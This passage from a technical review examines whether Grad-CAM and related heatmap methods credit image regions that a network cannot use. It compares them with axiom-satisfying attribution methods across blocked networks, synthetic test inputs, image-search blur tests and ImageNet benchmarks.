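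*Soft Local Completeness* also argues from test results that completeness isn't necessary, but this evidence is weaker. It reports the insertion area minus the deletion area, in percentage points, for DenseNet-201 on 10,000 ImageNet images. Grad-CAM, which doesn't guarantee completeness, scored 44.91, and Integrated Gradients on pixels, which does, scored 32.88. But DenseNet ends in pooling and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM's credits before ReLU are exact Shapley values if it explains the layer directly before the pooling. The gap may therefore be due more to comparing a coarse grid with single pixels than to breaking or satisfying an axiom. Integrated Gradients was also slightly better on deletion alone, with an area of 11.20 against 13.04.

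The new method scored 51.41 on the same measure. The measure favours this method, which fits its credits to the network's responses to partly hidden images, because insertion and deletion also test maps by hiding parts of images. The method also isn't guaranteed to satisfy the dummy axiom. Its smoothness term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, so a region that doesn't affect the network's output can pick up credit from a neighbouring region.

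## Do heatmaps credit regions the network cannot use?

Grad-CAM's formula allows it to credit a location that never affects the score. The only proven cases so far are toy heads and the search engine that Hamilton and colleagues built to ignore the left half of a picture. To find out whether this also happens in networks trained on photographs, we need cases where we know the correct credit.

One option is to control the data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and assumes that a trained classifier uses only the shapes. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object that training doesn't guarantee this, so they also design the network and set its weights by hand. Other researchers keep a trained network but cut some of its connections, so that part of the image cannot affect the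 score.

### Half a random network

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, start with a small network that they can analyse exactly. It has one convolutional layer with $K$ filters, followed by ReLU, max pooling and a single linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights to zero for the lower half of the pooled feature maps, so the score doesn't depend on the lower half of the image, except for a thin strip where filters overlap the boundary. They draw the other weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, as if the network were untrained.

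Grad-CAM here averages random gradients from the upper half with zeros from the lower half, so each channel's weight is a random number with mean zero. For given filters, the map's value before ReLU at any location $j$ is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation $s_j$ that depends on how active the channels are at $j$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which raises the mean to $s_j/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\,s_j$.

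For more than 20 filters, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a lower bound on the expected heatmap value:

$$\mathbb E[L_j]\geq\frac{K-20}{\sqrt K}\,\sqrt{\frac{P}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{Z}\,\lVert m_j\rVert.$$

$Z$ and $P$ are the numbers of locations before and after max pooling, and $\lVert m_j\rVert$ is the Euclidean norm of the image patch under location $j$, which is zero only if the patch is black. The bound doesn't depend on whether $j$ is in the connected half. If the two halves contain identical patches, Grad-CAM's expected values for those patches are the same, though only the one in the connected half can affect the score.

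The expectation is an average over random networks. A given active location in the disconnected half is equally likely to be positive or negative before ReLU, so it stays dark in half of these networks. The theorem therefore shows that Grad-CAM can't distinguish the two halves in an untrained network, not that it always highlights the wrong one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work showing that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, but they treat the focus on initialisation as the main limitation of the analysis and also test a trained network.

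### A trained VGG with a dead zone

Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a version of VGG-16 without its last max pooling layer, so the final feature maps have 14 by 14 locations. They fixed at zero the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of these maps to the first fully connected layer, then trained the network on ImageNet. It put the right label first for 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction. They attribute the small loss to ImageNet photographs usually having their subject near the centre.

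Cutting off nine of 14 rows hides much less than nine-fourteenths of the image, because each location in the top five rows responds to a wide area of pixels, its receptive field, which can extend far below it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the connections back through the layers and found that only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows cannot affect the score. They call this strip, 24% of the image, the dead zone.

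They made two sets of 100 images, with one image per set for each of 100 animal classes. Each image shows one animal inside the dead zone and another of the same class above it. For the first set, STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 pixel rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. The join is visible, so for the second set, STACK-GEN, they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on another and cropped the results to fit. The network's filters slide over the whole image and respond to the lower animal too, but the classification head can't use those responses.

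They scored how much of each heatmap fell in the dead zone by taking the square root of the sum of the squared values there and dividing it by the same quantity for the whole map. This score can differ from the dead zone's share of the credit. If a map's only nonzero values were a 3 inside the dead zone and a 4 outside, it would score 60 out of 100, although only 43% of the credit would be inside. A uniformly bright map would score 49. The table gives the average scores, where 0 is correct.

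| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Grad-CAM's maps are clearly better than uniform ones. A map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its squared brightness in the dead zone, whereas a uniform map has 24%. But the correct amount is zero, and seven of the eight methods put some brightness there.

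Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use no gradients. Score-CAM weights each channel by the network's response to the image masked by that channel's map, and Ablation-CAM weights it by how much the score drops when the channel is removed. Both multiply a whole feature map by a single number, so a channel that matters in the upper part of the image also adds credit to the lower part. XGrad-CAM, which corrects each channel's total, does no better than Grad-CAM, as we would expect, because its correction can raise a dummy's credit.

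HiResCAM is the only method in the table that gives the nine blocked rows no credit, because it uses each location's own gradient, which is zero there. Taimeskhanov and colleagues didn't test Integrated Gradients or sampled Shapley values, but both would also give these rows zero if applied to the final feature map. Integrated Gradients would do so because the gradients in these rows are zero along the whole path from the baseline, and Shapley values would because adding a blocked location to any coalition leaves the score unchanged.

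The 2025 extended abstract by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, reports the same scores. The scores come from one network and from images chosen to provoke the error, so we can't use them to estimate how much credit Grad-CAM would misplace in a typical photograph, where the bottom strip may contain only grass.

### Grids with a separate head for each image

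Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), blocked networks in a different way, which also let them compare methods at the same layer. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, using only ones the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. In their DiFull setting, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the score for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three.

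The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one. If a method highlights both when explaining the top-left score, it is responding to class features whether or not the head uses them. The localisation score is the share of positive credit inside the correct photograph, so a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25.

Suppose a channel has an average activation of 4 in both photographs of the repeated class and 0 in the other two. The top-left head multiplies the average for the top-left photograph by 3, so the score is 12. If we treat each photograph as one location, the gradients are 3, 0, 0 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.75 and gives credits of 3, 0, 0 and 3, so its localisation score is 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives credits of 12, 0, 0 and 0, so its localisation score is 1.

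The experiments, on VGG-11 and ResNet-18 with 2,000 attributions per method, fit this pattern. On the final feature map, Grad-CAM concentrated credit on both photographs of the repeated class. Integrated Gradients, applied to the same layer, localised almost perfectly. Gradient times input and Layer-CAM, which also keep a separate gradient for each location, did equally well.

Rao and colleagues also ran the grid through an unblocked network, with a different class in each photograph. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM localised about equally well on the final feature map. Channels that respond to a dog are mostly inactive in a photograph of a bus, so Grad-CAM's use of one weight for a channel's whole map causes little error. The error becomes large only if a region that the head ignores also activates the channels that matter for the class.

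Results varied greatly by layer. On the input image, Integrated Gradients still gave almost no credit to disconnected photographs, but in the unblocked network its pixel-level map was so noisy that positive credit was nearly as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM did badly on the input in both settings. The only "feature maps" there are the three colour channels, so it can only add up the image's colours with three fixed weights. Its maps showed edges all over the grid.

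This comparison removes an advantage Grad-CAM has in many published rankings, where researchers apply it to the last layer and Integrated Gradients to the pixels. Grad-CAM then has to explain only the network's head, which is a much easier task. For coarse localisation, Rao and colleagues suggest using Integrated Gradients or gradient times input on the final layer instead of Grad-CAM.

A follow-up paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), found similar trends in seven networks, including ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet. It also tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that use special rules to pass credit backwards through the network. One version localised very well at every layer, but Rao and colleagues show that we can rewrite a network without changing its outputs so that LRP gives high credit to pixels that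 don't affect the score. A good DiFull result for one form of a network therefore doesn't guarantee that LRP respects the dummy axiom.

They describe DiFull as a necessary test but not a sufficient one, because it can't show whether a method distributes credit correctly within the right photograph. For example, a map that highlighted only the sky above the dog in the top-left photograph would still get a perfect score of 1.

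### Inputs built to test the axioms

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, in *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022), keep the network's weights fixed and construct the input instead. They start from an image of random noise and optimise the pixels of small patches until the patches affect the scores in a chosen way.

To test the dummy axiom, they generate a patch $p$ that raises the score of class $a$, and a second patch $q$ that raises the score of another class, $b$, but should leave $a$ unchanged. Let $v_a(S)$ be the score for class $a$ when the noise image contains the patches in $S$. Along with a term that makes $q$ activate class $b$, they minimise

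$$\big(v_a(\{p,q\})-v_a(\{p\})\big)^2+\big(v_a(\{q\})-v_a(\emptyset)\big)^2.$$

The brackets contain the two marginal contributions of $q$ in a two-player game. If both are zero, $q$ is a dummy. Each method then explains the score for class $a$, and the test measures the share of the total credit that the method assigns to $q$.

Two more tests use similar patches. For class sensitivity, Khakzar and colleagues generate one patch that affects only class $a$ and check whether the explanations for $a$ and $b$ differ. For saturation, they generate two patches that each produce the full score on their own, so by symmetry both should get the same credit. The table gives the results for six of their nine methods. Lower is better in the first two columns and higher is better in the last.

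| Method | Credit to the null patch | Same patch credited for both classes | Credit shared between saturated patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 | 0.845 | −0.571 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.979 | 0.703 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.934 | 0.221 |

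(Extremal perturbation searches for the smallest region that is enough to preserve the prediction. DeepSHAP combines Shapley values with the backpropagation rules of DeepLIFT.)

On the null patch, the methods rank in nearly the reverse of the order the theory suggests. Integrated Gradients provably satisfies a dummy axiom but gives the patch substantial credit, while Grad-CAM has no such guarantee and does well. Khakzar and colleagues conclude that proofs aren't enough and that researchers must also test whether a finished method obeys its axioms.

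This conclusion is sound for DeepSHAP. The proof applies to exact Shapley values, but DeepSHAP approximates them with a fixed backward pass that doesn't converge to them. An exact calculation with the two patches as players would need only four network outputs and would, by construction, give $q$ almost no credit.

The result for Integrated Gradients is harder to interpret. Its dummy axiom covers features that never affect the output at any value, while the test only requires that adding or removing the whole patch makes no difference. Consider

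$$f=x_1+x_1x_2(1-x_2),$$

with the input at $(1,1)$ and the baseline at $(0,0)$. Removing $x_2$ never changes the output, so the Shapley values are 1 and 0. But $x_2$ does matter at intermediate values, and Integrated Gradients gives credits of 7/6 and −1/6. A network could likewise respond to a half-faded patch while ignoring both the full patch and the noise.

The patch is null only compared with a random-noise baseline, and it may deserve credit under the black baseline that users of Integrated Gradients often choose. The patches also aren't perfectly null, since removing one changed the output by about 7% on average.

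Grad-CAM's good score may reflect the layer it was applied to. Khakzar and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM++ on each block of a ResNet. It scored 0.453 on the last block and between 0.815 and 0.906 on the three earlier blocks, where it credited the null patch far more. The last-block score almost matches the 0.452 in the table, which suggests that the table's results for CAM methods come from that block, where Grad-CAM before ReLU is exact for a ResNet. If so, the table compares exact credits for a coarse map with Integrated Gradients on pixels, the kind of comparison Rao and colleagues warn against.

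The saturation column is weaker evidence about symmetry because it measures a correlation across images, so a method that always gave the second patch ten times the credit of the first would still get a perfect 1. Khakzar and colleagues also caution that a method may credit both patches only because it credits everything. Guided backpropagation has the highest saturation score, but it also credits the null patch and gives nearly the same explanation for both classes.

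### Averaging, receptive fields and upsampling

The experiments show three sources of misplaced credit. Averaging the gradients spreads credit between locations of the feature map. Receptive fields make it less clear which pixels each location corresponds to. Enlarging the finished map to the size of the image, called upsampling, spreads credit across the borders between cells.

All three are present in the blocked VGG. Each row of its final feature map covers 16 pixel rows, so the five connected rows cover pixel rows 1 to 80.

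| Pixel rows | Can these pixels affect the score? | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–80 | Yes | Can be positive | Can be positive |
| 81–88 | Yes | Positive only through upsampling | Can be positive |
| 89–170 | Yes | Zero | Can be positive |
| 171–224 | No | Zero | Can be positive, always wrongly |

HiResCAM and Grad-CAM use the same network, gradients and upsampling, and differ only in that Grad-CAM averages the gradients across each feature map. HiResCAM gives the dead zone exactly zero credit, so the averaging must cause the credit that Grad-CAM gives it.

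Upsampling has a much smaller effect. Software usually interpolates the pixels between the centres of neighbouring cells. If a cell has a credit of 1 and the one below it has 0, the value falls steadily from 1 to 0 between their centres, so the upper half of the lower cell gets some credit. Here that is eight pixels, which leaves a gap of more than 80 pixel rows before the dead zone. In DiFull, Rao and colleagues attribute the small remaining errors of Integrated Gradients to upsampling. With a 7 by 7 map on a 224-pixel image, credit would spread 16 pixels into the lower cell, enough to matter for a small marker next to a lung.

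Receptive fields cause the opposite error in the blocked VGG. HiResCAM leaves rows 89 to 170 blank, even though pixels there can affect the score. Its map is blank over 61% of the image, whereas the dead zone covers only 24%, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues count this as a flaw. HiResCAM correctly gives the blocked locations no credit. The error comes from treating a location as if it represented only the 16-pixel patch beneath it. The lowest connected locations respond to pixels almost 100 rows below their centres, although pixels near the edge of a receptive field usually have less influence than those in the middle.

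Rao and colleagues isolate this effect with a setting called DiPart, where the whole grid passes through the convolutional layers together but each photograph has its own head, so receptive fields can cross the borders between photographs. In the supplement to *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), they show that pixel-level gradient methods then credit a narrow band outside the correct photograph. Pixels in this band can change the score, so crediting them isn't an error.

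The three problems need different fixes. Keeping each location's own gradient removes the averaging error, and showing the map as a grid of squares, without interpolation, removes the smear. Neither step helps with receptive fields, because any method that stops at the last feature map cannot show which pixels activated that map. To find those pixels, we have to carry the attribution back to the image, which brings in the noise that Rao and colleagues found in pixel-level maps.

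### From blocked networks to ordinary ones

These experiments show that the dummy violation occurs in trained networks on realistic images, and that it can be large enough for the heatmap to highlight a whole animal that the network cannot use. But the researchers created the ignored region themselves in each blocked network.

In networks that pool the final feature map before one linear layer, DiFull's block also creates the averaging error. In an ordinary ResNet-18, each channel's gradients are equal at all locations, so averaging them changes nothing. DiFull gives the network a head that uses only a quarter of the grid. The gradients are then unequal, and averaging them makes Grad-CAM wrong. Grad-CAM's failure on ResNet-18 in DiFull therefore doesn't carry over to the final feature map of the unmodified network. Of the seven networks in the 2023 study, all but VGG-11 and VGG-19 pool this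 way.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues argue that their theorem is relevant to modern networks because most since ResNet end in a single linear layer. But the theorem applies only if the head has separate weights for each location, and a ResNet's pooling gives every location the same weights.

The results carry over better to networks like VGG-16, whose fully connected layers can treat the same feature differently in different places. But training rarely sets the weights for a whole region to zero, and random crops and flips show the network each object in many positions, which should make the weights more even. We should therefore expect smaller errors than in the blocked version.

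The risk is greater if the images always have the same layout. Rao and colleagues point to models that learn to rely on a fixed region. In chest X-rays, for example, the lungs are in roughly the same place every time, so a fully connected head could learn to ignore the corners. Grad-CAM could then highlight a marker in a corner that the model doesn't use.

We can check a particular network for this without blocking anything. Before ReLU, the difference between its Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps is exactly the effect of averaging the gradients, and one backward pass gives the gradients for both maps.

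## How much do axiom violations change explanations of ordinary networks?

In a blocked network, we know that part of the image deserves no credit, so any brightness there on the map is an error. Ordinary networks have no such region, so researchers need another way to check Grad-CAM's map. They can compare it with exact credits only for the few network designs that have a formula for those credits. For other networks, they compare how Grad-CAM and a method with better axiomatic support score on the same masking test.

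A higher score doesn't always mean better attributions. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared heatmaps with occlusion maps, Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation, at 0.261, just ahead of Grad-CAM at 0.254. Yet of the two, only Guided Grad-CAM later failed the randomisation test.

### Blurring the results of an image search

Hamilton and colleagues tested attribution methods on image search engines that pool the feature maps of two photographs and compute the cosine similarity of the results. They built the engines from four networks. DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and VGG-11 were trained on ImageNet's labels. MoCo v2, also a ResNet-50, was trained without labels, by matching altered copies of the same photograph.

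The experiment used photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. It paired each photograph, which had a chosen object filling more than 5% of the image, with a similar photograph containing an object of the same class. Each method then explained why the engine rated the two as similar. The test blurred the 30% of pixels with the highest attribution and measured how far the similarity fell, with a larger fall indicating a better explanation.

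They repeated the test on MS COCO (more everyday scenes), Stanford Online Products (shop photographs) and CUB (200 species of birds). Each cell below gives the fall in similarity for Grad-CAM, then Integrated Gradients on the feature maps, then a KernelSHAP-type estimate on the feature maps.

| Network | PASCAL VOC | MS COCO | Products | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.12, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.12, 0.14, 0.17 | 0.13, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 |
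| MoCo v2 | 0.19, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.23, 0.24, 0.28 | 0.20, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.26, 0.34, 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.08, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.07, 0.07, 0.09 | 0.07, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.07, 0.14, 0.14 |
| VGG-11 | 0.09, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.15, 0.23, 0.22 |

On PASCAL VOC, Integrated Gradients finds pixels that matter clearly more to the similarity than those Grad-CAM finds. On MS COCO, its advantage over Grad-CAM shrinks to between 0 and 0.02, while the KernelSHAP-type estimate keeps a lead of 0.02 to 0.05. The gap is widest on the birds. For a fifth network, a ResNet-50 trained specifically to compare birds, the similarity falls by 0.14 with Grad-CAM and by 0.41 with either of the other two methods. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the standard errors are far too small to affect these digits, so the random choice of images doesn't explain the differences.

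Averaging the gradients can't explain them either, so other differences must be responsible. All these networks, even the one built from VGG-11, pool their feature maps, so each channel's gradient is the same at every location and averaging changes nothing.

One is curvature, since cosine similarity isn't a linear function of the pooled features. Another is the baseline. Integrated Gradients can't start from zero activations here, because a zero vector has no direction and its cosine is undefined. Hamilton and colleagues instead used the features of an image blurred with the same 25-pixel blur as in the test. The credits from Integrated Gradients and the KernelSHAP-type estimate therefore describe almost exactly the change that the test makes.

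Suppose a score adds the activations at two locations, and blurring the image lowers the first activation from 5 to 4 and the second from 3 to 0. Relative to a baseline of zero, the credits are 5 and 3. Relative to the blurred image, they are 1 and 3. Both pairs are exact Shapley values, but only the second pair ranks the locations correctly for this test, because blurring the second location lowers the score more.

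In the blur test, Grad-CAM's maps can be noticeably worse at finding the pixels whose blurring affects the network's output. The test doesn't separate the effect of breaking axioms from the effect of using a mismatched baseline.

### Why the efficiency errors are so large

On the same PASCAL VOC pairs, Hamilton and colleagues also compared the sum of each method's credits with the total that efficiency requires, which is the pair's similarity minus its similarity after blurring one image. The gap was between 0.46 and 14.9 for Grad-CAM and between 0.02 and 0.05 for Integrated Gradients on the feature maps.

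Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, and it can't be negative here because these networks' features are never negative, so the required total always lies between −1 and 1. Grad-CAM's credits miss that total by 14.9, so they must add up to about 14 or more. They should add up to zero before ReLU for any engine based on cosine similarity, which would keep the error below 1. The rest of the error must come from ReLU or from the scale on which the software reports the map.

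Scale affects neither the normalised heatmap nor the set of pixels that the blur test selects. We should therefore expect the efficiency error to be only weakly related to the blur results, and the data are consistent with this.

| Network | Efficiency error of Grad-CAM, VOC | Efficiency error of Grad-CAM, COCO | Lead of Integrated Gradients in the blur test, VOC | Lead of Integrated Gradients in the blur test, COCO |
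|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 12.8 | 12.3 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MoCo v2 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 14.9 | 15.8 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| VGG-11 | 4.20 | 3.47 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The error hardly changes from one dataset to the other, but the lead in the blur test nearly disappears. MoCo v2 and ResNet-50 have the same architecture, yet their errors differ by a factor of about 32. On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM still produces about three-quarters of the fall that Integrated Gradients does for both models.

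Another comparison on DenseNet-121 supports this reading. Hamilton and colleagues also tested the Search Activation Map, which uses the exact credits for a search engine that multiplies pooled features without converting the result to a cosine. Its credits missed the required total by 0.56 and Grad-CAM's missed it by 12.8, but both methods lowered the similarity by 0.12.

Grad-CAM's raw values are unsuitable for uses where the scale matters, such as adding up the credit inside one lung or comparing values between two patients.

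### SHAP on image segments

The highest scores in these blur tests come from methods that hide parts of the photograph itself. On PASCAL VOC, KernelSHAP lowered the similarity by 0.14 to 0.30, and Partition SHAP, which divides the image into a hierarchy of squares, lowered it by 0.16 to 0.30. These methods differ from Grad-CAM in too many other ways to attribute their wide lead to Shapley values alone.

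KernelSHAP's players were about 50 segments that follow the visible edges in the photograph, so its top 30% can trace the outline of a dog. A feature-map method instead selects a smooth patch from an enlarged 7 by 7 grid. KernelSHAP also used far more computation.

Like KernelSHAP, LIME hides segments at random and fits a simple model to the network's responses, but it weights the samples differently, so its credits aren't Shapley values. On PASCAL VOC, their sum missed the required total by 0.10 to 0.27. With about the same segments, LIME still came within 0.02 of KernelSHAP in the blur test on every network. Most of KernelSHAP's lead over Grad-CAM may therefore come from working with image segments rather than from the Shapley axioms.

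Even simple occlusion, which slides a 20-pixel square over the photograph and records how the similarity changes, did well. On PASCAL VOC it came within 0.03 of Integrated Gradients on the feature maps, and on MS COCO it beat Integrated Gradients on all four networks. This fits the argument in *Soft Local Completeness* that a method can score well without satisfying completeness.

### Learned weights that differ between locations

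A direct comparison with exact credits avoids these difficulties. Draelos and Carin made one by removing the pooling from ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, so that a single fully connected layer had its own weight for every channel at every location. This changes the architecture but doesn't block any part of the image, so any unevenness in the weights comes from ordinary training.

Draelos and Carin started with convolutional layers pretrained on ImageNet, then trained all the layers further on 7,087 photographs from PASCAL VOC and a related dataset, using only labels for whole images. With this head, HiResCAM gives each location's exact contribution to the score. They measured the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences) between Grad-CAM's map and HiResCAM's.

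The average distance for each class ranged from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for aeroplanes on the DenseNet, and from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes on the ResNet. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for all 20 classes, but this follows from the proof and isn't an experimental result.

An L2 distance depends on the size and scale of the maps. Two 7 by 7 maps with values from 0 to 1 can be at most 7 apart. On such maps, a distance of 3.03 would mean a typical difference of 0.43 per cell, which is easy to see, while a distance of 0.63 would mean a difference of 0.09, which a viewer might miss. On both networks, birds, cats and dogs were among the classes with larger distances, and chairs and sofas had small ones.

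Draelos and Carin then asked online workers to compare the two maps for each of 250 image-class pairs. The workers saw the maps side by side in random order, without knowing which method had made each. Five people answered each of three questions about each pair, for a total of 3,750 answers.

| Question | Classes where workers chose Grad-CAM more often | Classes where workers chose HiResCAM more often | Ties |
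|---|---|---|---|
| Which highlighted region is bigger? | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Which is smoother or rounder? | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Which is more focused on the object? | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The differences were often large. For dogs, 71% of the answers rated Grad-CAM's region as bigger and 14% rated HiResCAM's. For sofas, 80% rated Grad-CAM as more focused on the object and 13% rated HiResCAM as more focused. The workers thus tended to prefer Grad-CAM, whose map departs from the network's calculation.

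Grad-CAM was also slightly better at outlining objects. Draelos and Carin measured intersection over union, which is the area inside both the highlighted region and the object's outline, divided by the area inside either. They chose the best brightness threshold for each method, class and network. The average was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet.

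These averages don't show that each method did better on some classes. On the DenseNet, HiResCAM outlined birds better, with an overlap of 31.4% against Grad-CAM's 25.4%, although birds were one of the classes where Grad-CAM was furthest from the exact credits. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM outlined sofas better, by 36.3% to 28.3%. Since HiResCAM shows what the head used, Draelos and Carin take its low overlap as a sign that both networks rely partly on backgrounds and other objects.

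They also traced one image through the channels that contributed most to each map. Averaging the gradients had given more weight to channels that happened to cover more of the object, which plausibly explains why Grad-CAM's regions look bigger. A channel may respond to a whole dog while the network's head uses that response mainly at the face, but Grad-CAM can only display the channel's full response.

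In photographs, such an expansion may just extend the highlight from a dog's face to the whole dog. It can be more misleading in medicine. Draelos and Carin show two examples from a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. They picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so we can't tell from them how often it occurs.

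### Directly before the pooling

Cai ran a much larger comparison, on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and twelve networks (eight CNNs and four sizes of Swin Transformer). Each method explained the class that the network had predicted, even when the prediction was wrong, because the map should show what the network did. As a control, one method gave each channel a random weight between −1 and 1.

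All but one of the networks pool their feature maps and apply a single linear layer. When Cai explained the layer directly before the pooling, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM gave the same maps as Grad-CAM, which follows from the algebra. ShapleyCAM could still differ slightly, because Cai used an output that combines the raw score with the class probability and is therefore nonlinear.

When ResNet-50 saw only the highlighted regions, its class probability dropped by an average of 13.84% with Grad-CAM, 13.85% with ShapleyCAM and 67.35% with random weights. Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM differed on this measure by at most 0.07 points across the seven CNNs that use pooling, and by at most 0.03 across the Swin Transformers. On ADCC, a composite measure that also rewards simple and consistent maps, ShapleyCAM scored higher than Grad-CAM on all eleven networks, by at most 0.15 points.

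The choice of output changed Grad-CAM's average drop much more than the second-order correction did, which changed it by only 0.02. On ResNet-18, the average drop was 30.20% for the raw score, 32.55% for the probability and about 18.7% for the combined output. Part of the combined output's improvement may only reflect broader maps, since the map's complexity, a measure of its overall brightness, rose from 27.58 for the raw score to about 38.7.

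The same algebra limits what Expected Grad-CAM can gain at this layer. In *Not All CAMs Are Complete*, Buono and colleagues treat Integrated Grad-CAM and a SmoothGrad version of Grad-CAM as special cases of one formula that differ only in how they perturb the input. They report that their own choice of perturbations gives explanations that are more faithful, better localised and more robust.

However, when a linear layer computes a raw score from pooled feature maps, the gradient is the same for every perturbation. The layer's weights predict every change in the score exactly, so their infidelity is zero, and Grad-CAM already uses these weights. A completeness-based method can improve on them only if the explained output is nonlinear, the layer is further from the score, or the network has a different head. SmoothGrad variants are no worse in this case, despite the theorem that they are suboptimal,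 because averaging identical gradients gives the same gradient.

### Do the VGG-16 results count against the axioms?

VGG-16 was the only network in the benchmark with several fully connected layers, and the methods did differ on it. Cai explained the layer before the network's adaptive pooling, which keeps a 7 by 7 grid. The last measure in the table, average drop in deletion, is calculated by hiding the highlighted regions instead of keeping them, so a higher value is better.

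| Method | Complexity | Average drop (lower is better) | Increase in confidence (higher is better) | Average drop in deletion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 16.84 | 72.39 | 4.64 | 15.07 |
| HiResCAM | 27.90 | 25.07 | 27.72 | 35.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 30.06 | 22.67 | 29.99 | 38.68 |
| XGrad-CAM | 30.98 | 20.42 | 32.51 | 40.24 |

HiResCAM, which satisfies the dummy axiom, does worse than Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM on all three measures. Someone who rejects the axiomatic approach could take this as evidence that keeping each location's own gradient makes explanations less faithful.

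But HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't cover VGG-16's head, so none of these maps is exact and the table compares approximations.

The measures' preference for broader maps can also distort the comparison by favouring a map whose credits are wrong. Suppose a linear head has weights 3 and 1 at two locations with activations 4 and 2. The score is 14, and HiResCAM returns the exact credits, 12 and 2. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 2 and returns 8 and 4. After normalisation, HiResCAM's map is 1 and 0.17, while Grad-CAM's is broader, at 1 and 0.5.

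If we multiply the activations by HiResCAM's map, the score falls from 14 to 12.3 (12%). With Grad-CAM's map, it falls only to 13 (7%). If we instead hide the parts each map highlights, the score falls by 88% with HiResCAM and by 93% with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's map scores better on both tests even though it is wrong, because it keeps more of the second location in the first test and hides more of it in the second.

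In the VGG-16 table, the methods' ranking on all three measures matches their ranking by complexity. The same pattern appears when Cai applies the methods to the last convolutional layer of six networks that use pooling. Gradients in that layer can differ between locations, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM no longer coincide.

| Network | HiResCAM: complexity | HiResCAM: average drop | Grad-CAM: complexity | Grad-CAM: average drop |
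|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 37.04 | 21.47 | 38.36 | 20.03 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.21 | 18.00 | 36.36 | 16.91 |
| ResNet-101 | 37.78 | 15.45 | 38.97 | 14.59 |
| ResNet-152 | 37.78 | 15.02 | 38.86 | 14.11 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 40.03 | 14.60 | 40.75 | 13.69 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 44.19 | 15.90 | 42.15 | 16.97 |

On five networks, Grad-CAM has a brighter map and a smaller drop than HiResCAM, while the reverse is true on MobileNet-V2. Factors other than brightness also matter, since Grad-CAM++ often has brighter maps than Grad-CAM and still does worse. These differences of about one point don't show which method assigns credit more accurately.

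HiResCAM's results on VGG-16 also call for caution. Its average drop rises from 25.07% at the 7 by 7 grid before the adaptive pooling to 73.26% at the last convolutional layer, where random weights score 74.95%. Only a ReLU and a max pooling layer separate the two. Max pooling keeps the largest of every four activations in a channel, and both operations pass a gradient only to the activations they keep. Before HiResCAM's own ReLU, the credits in each block of four cells at the convolutional layer therefore add up to the credit of the corresponding cell in the 7 by 7 grid.

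The map at the convolutional layer thus gives each part of the image the same total credit as before, on a finer and patchier grid. Its complexity falls from 27.90 to 12.34. Average drop rises by 48 points, probably because the map is patchier and is then normalised, rather than because the credits are worse.

Cai acknowledges this weakness. Fake-CAM, an uninformative map that highlights every pixel except one, scores nearly perfectly on several of these measures. A fairer comparison would make every method keep or hide the same amount of the image, as the blur test does by always selecting 30% of the pixels.

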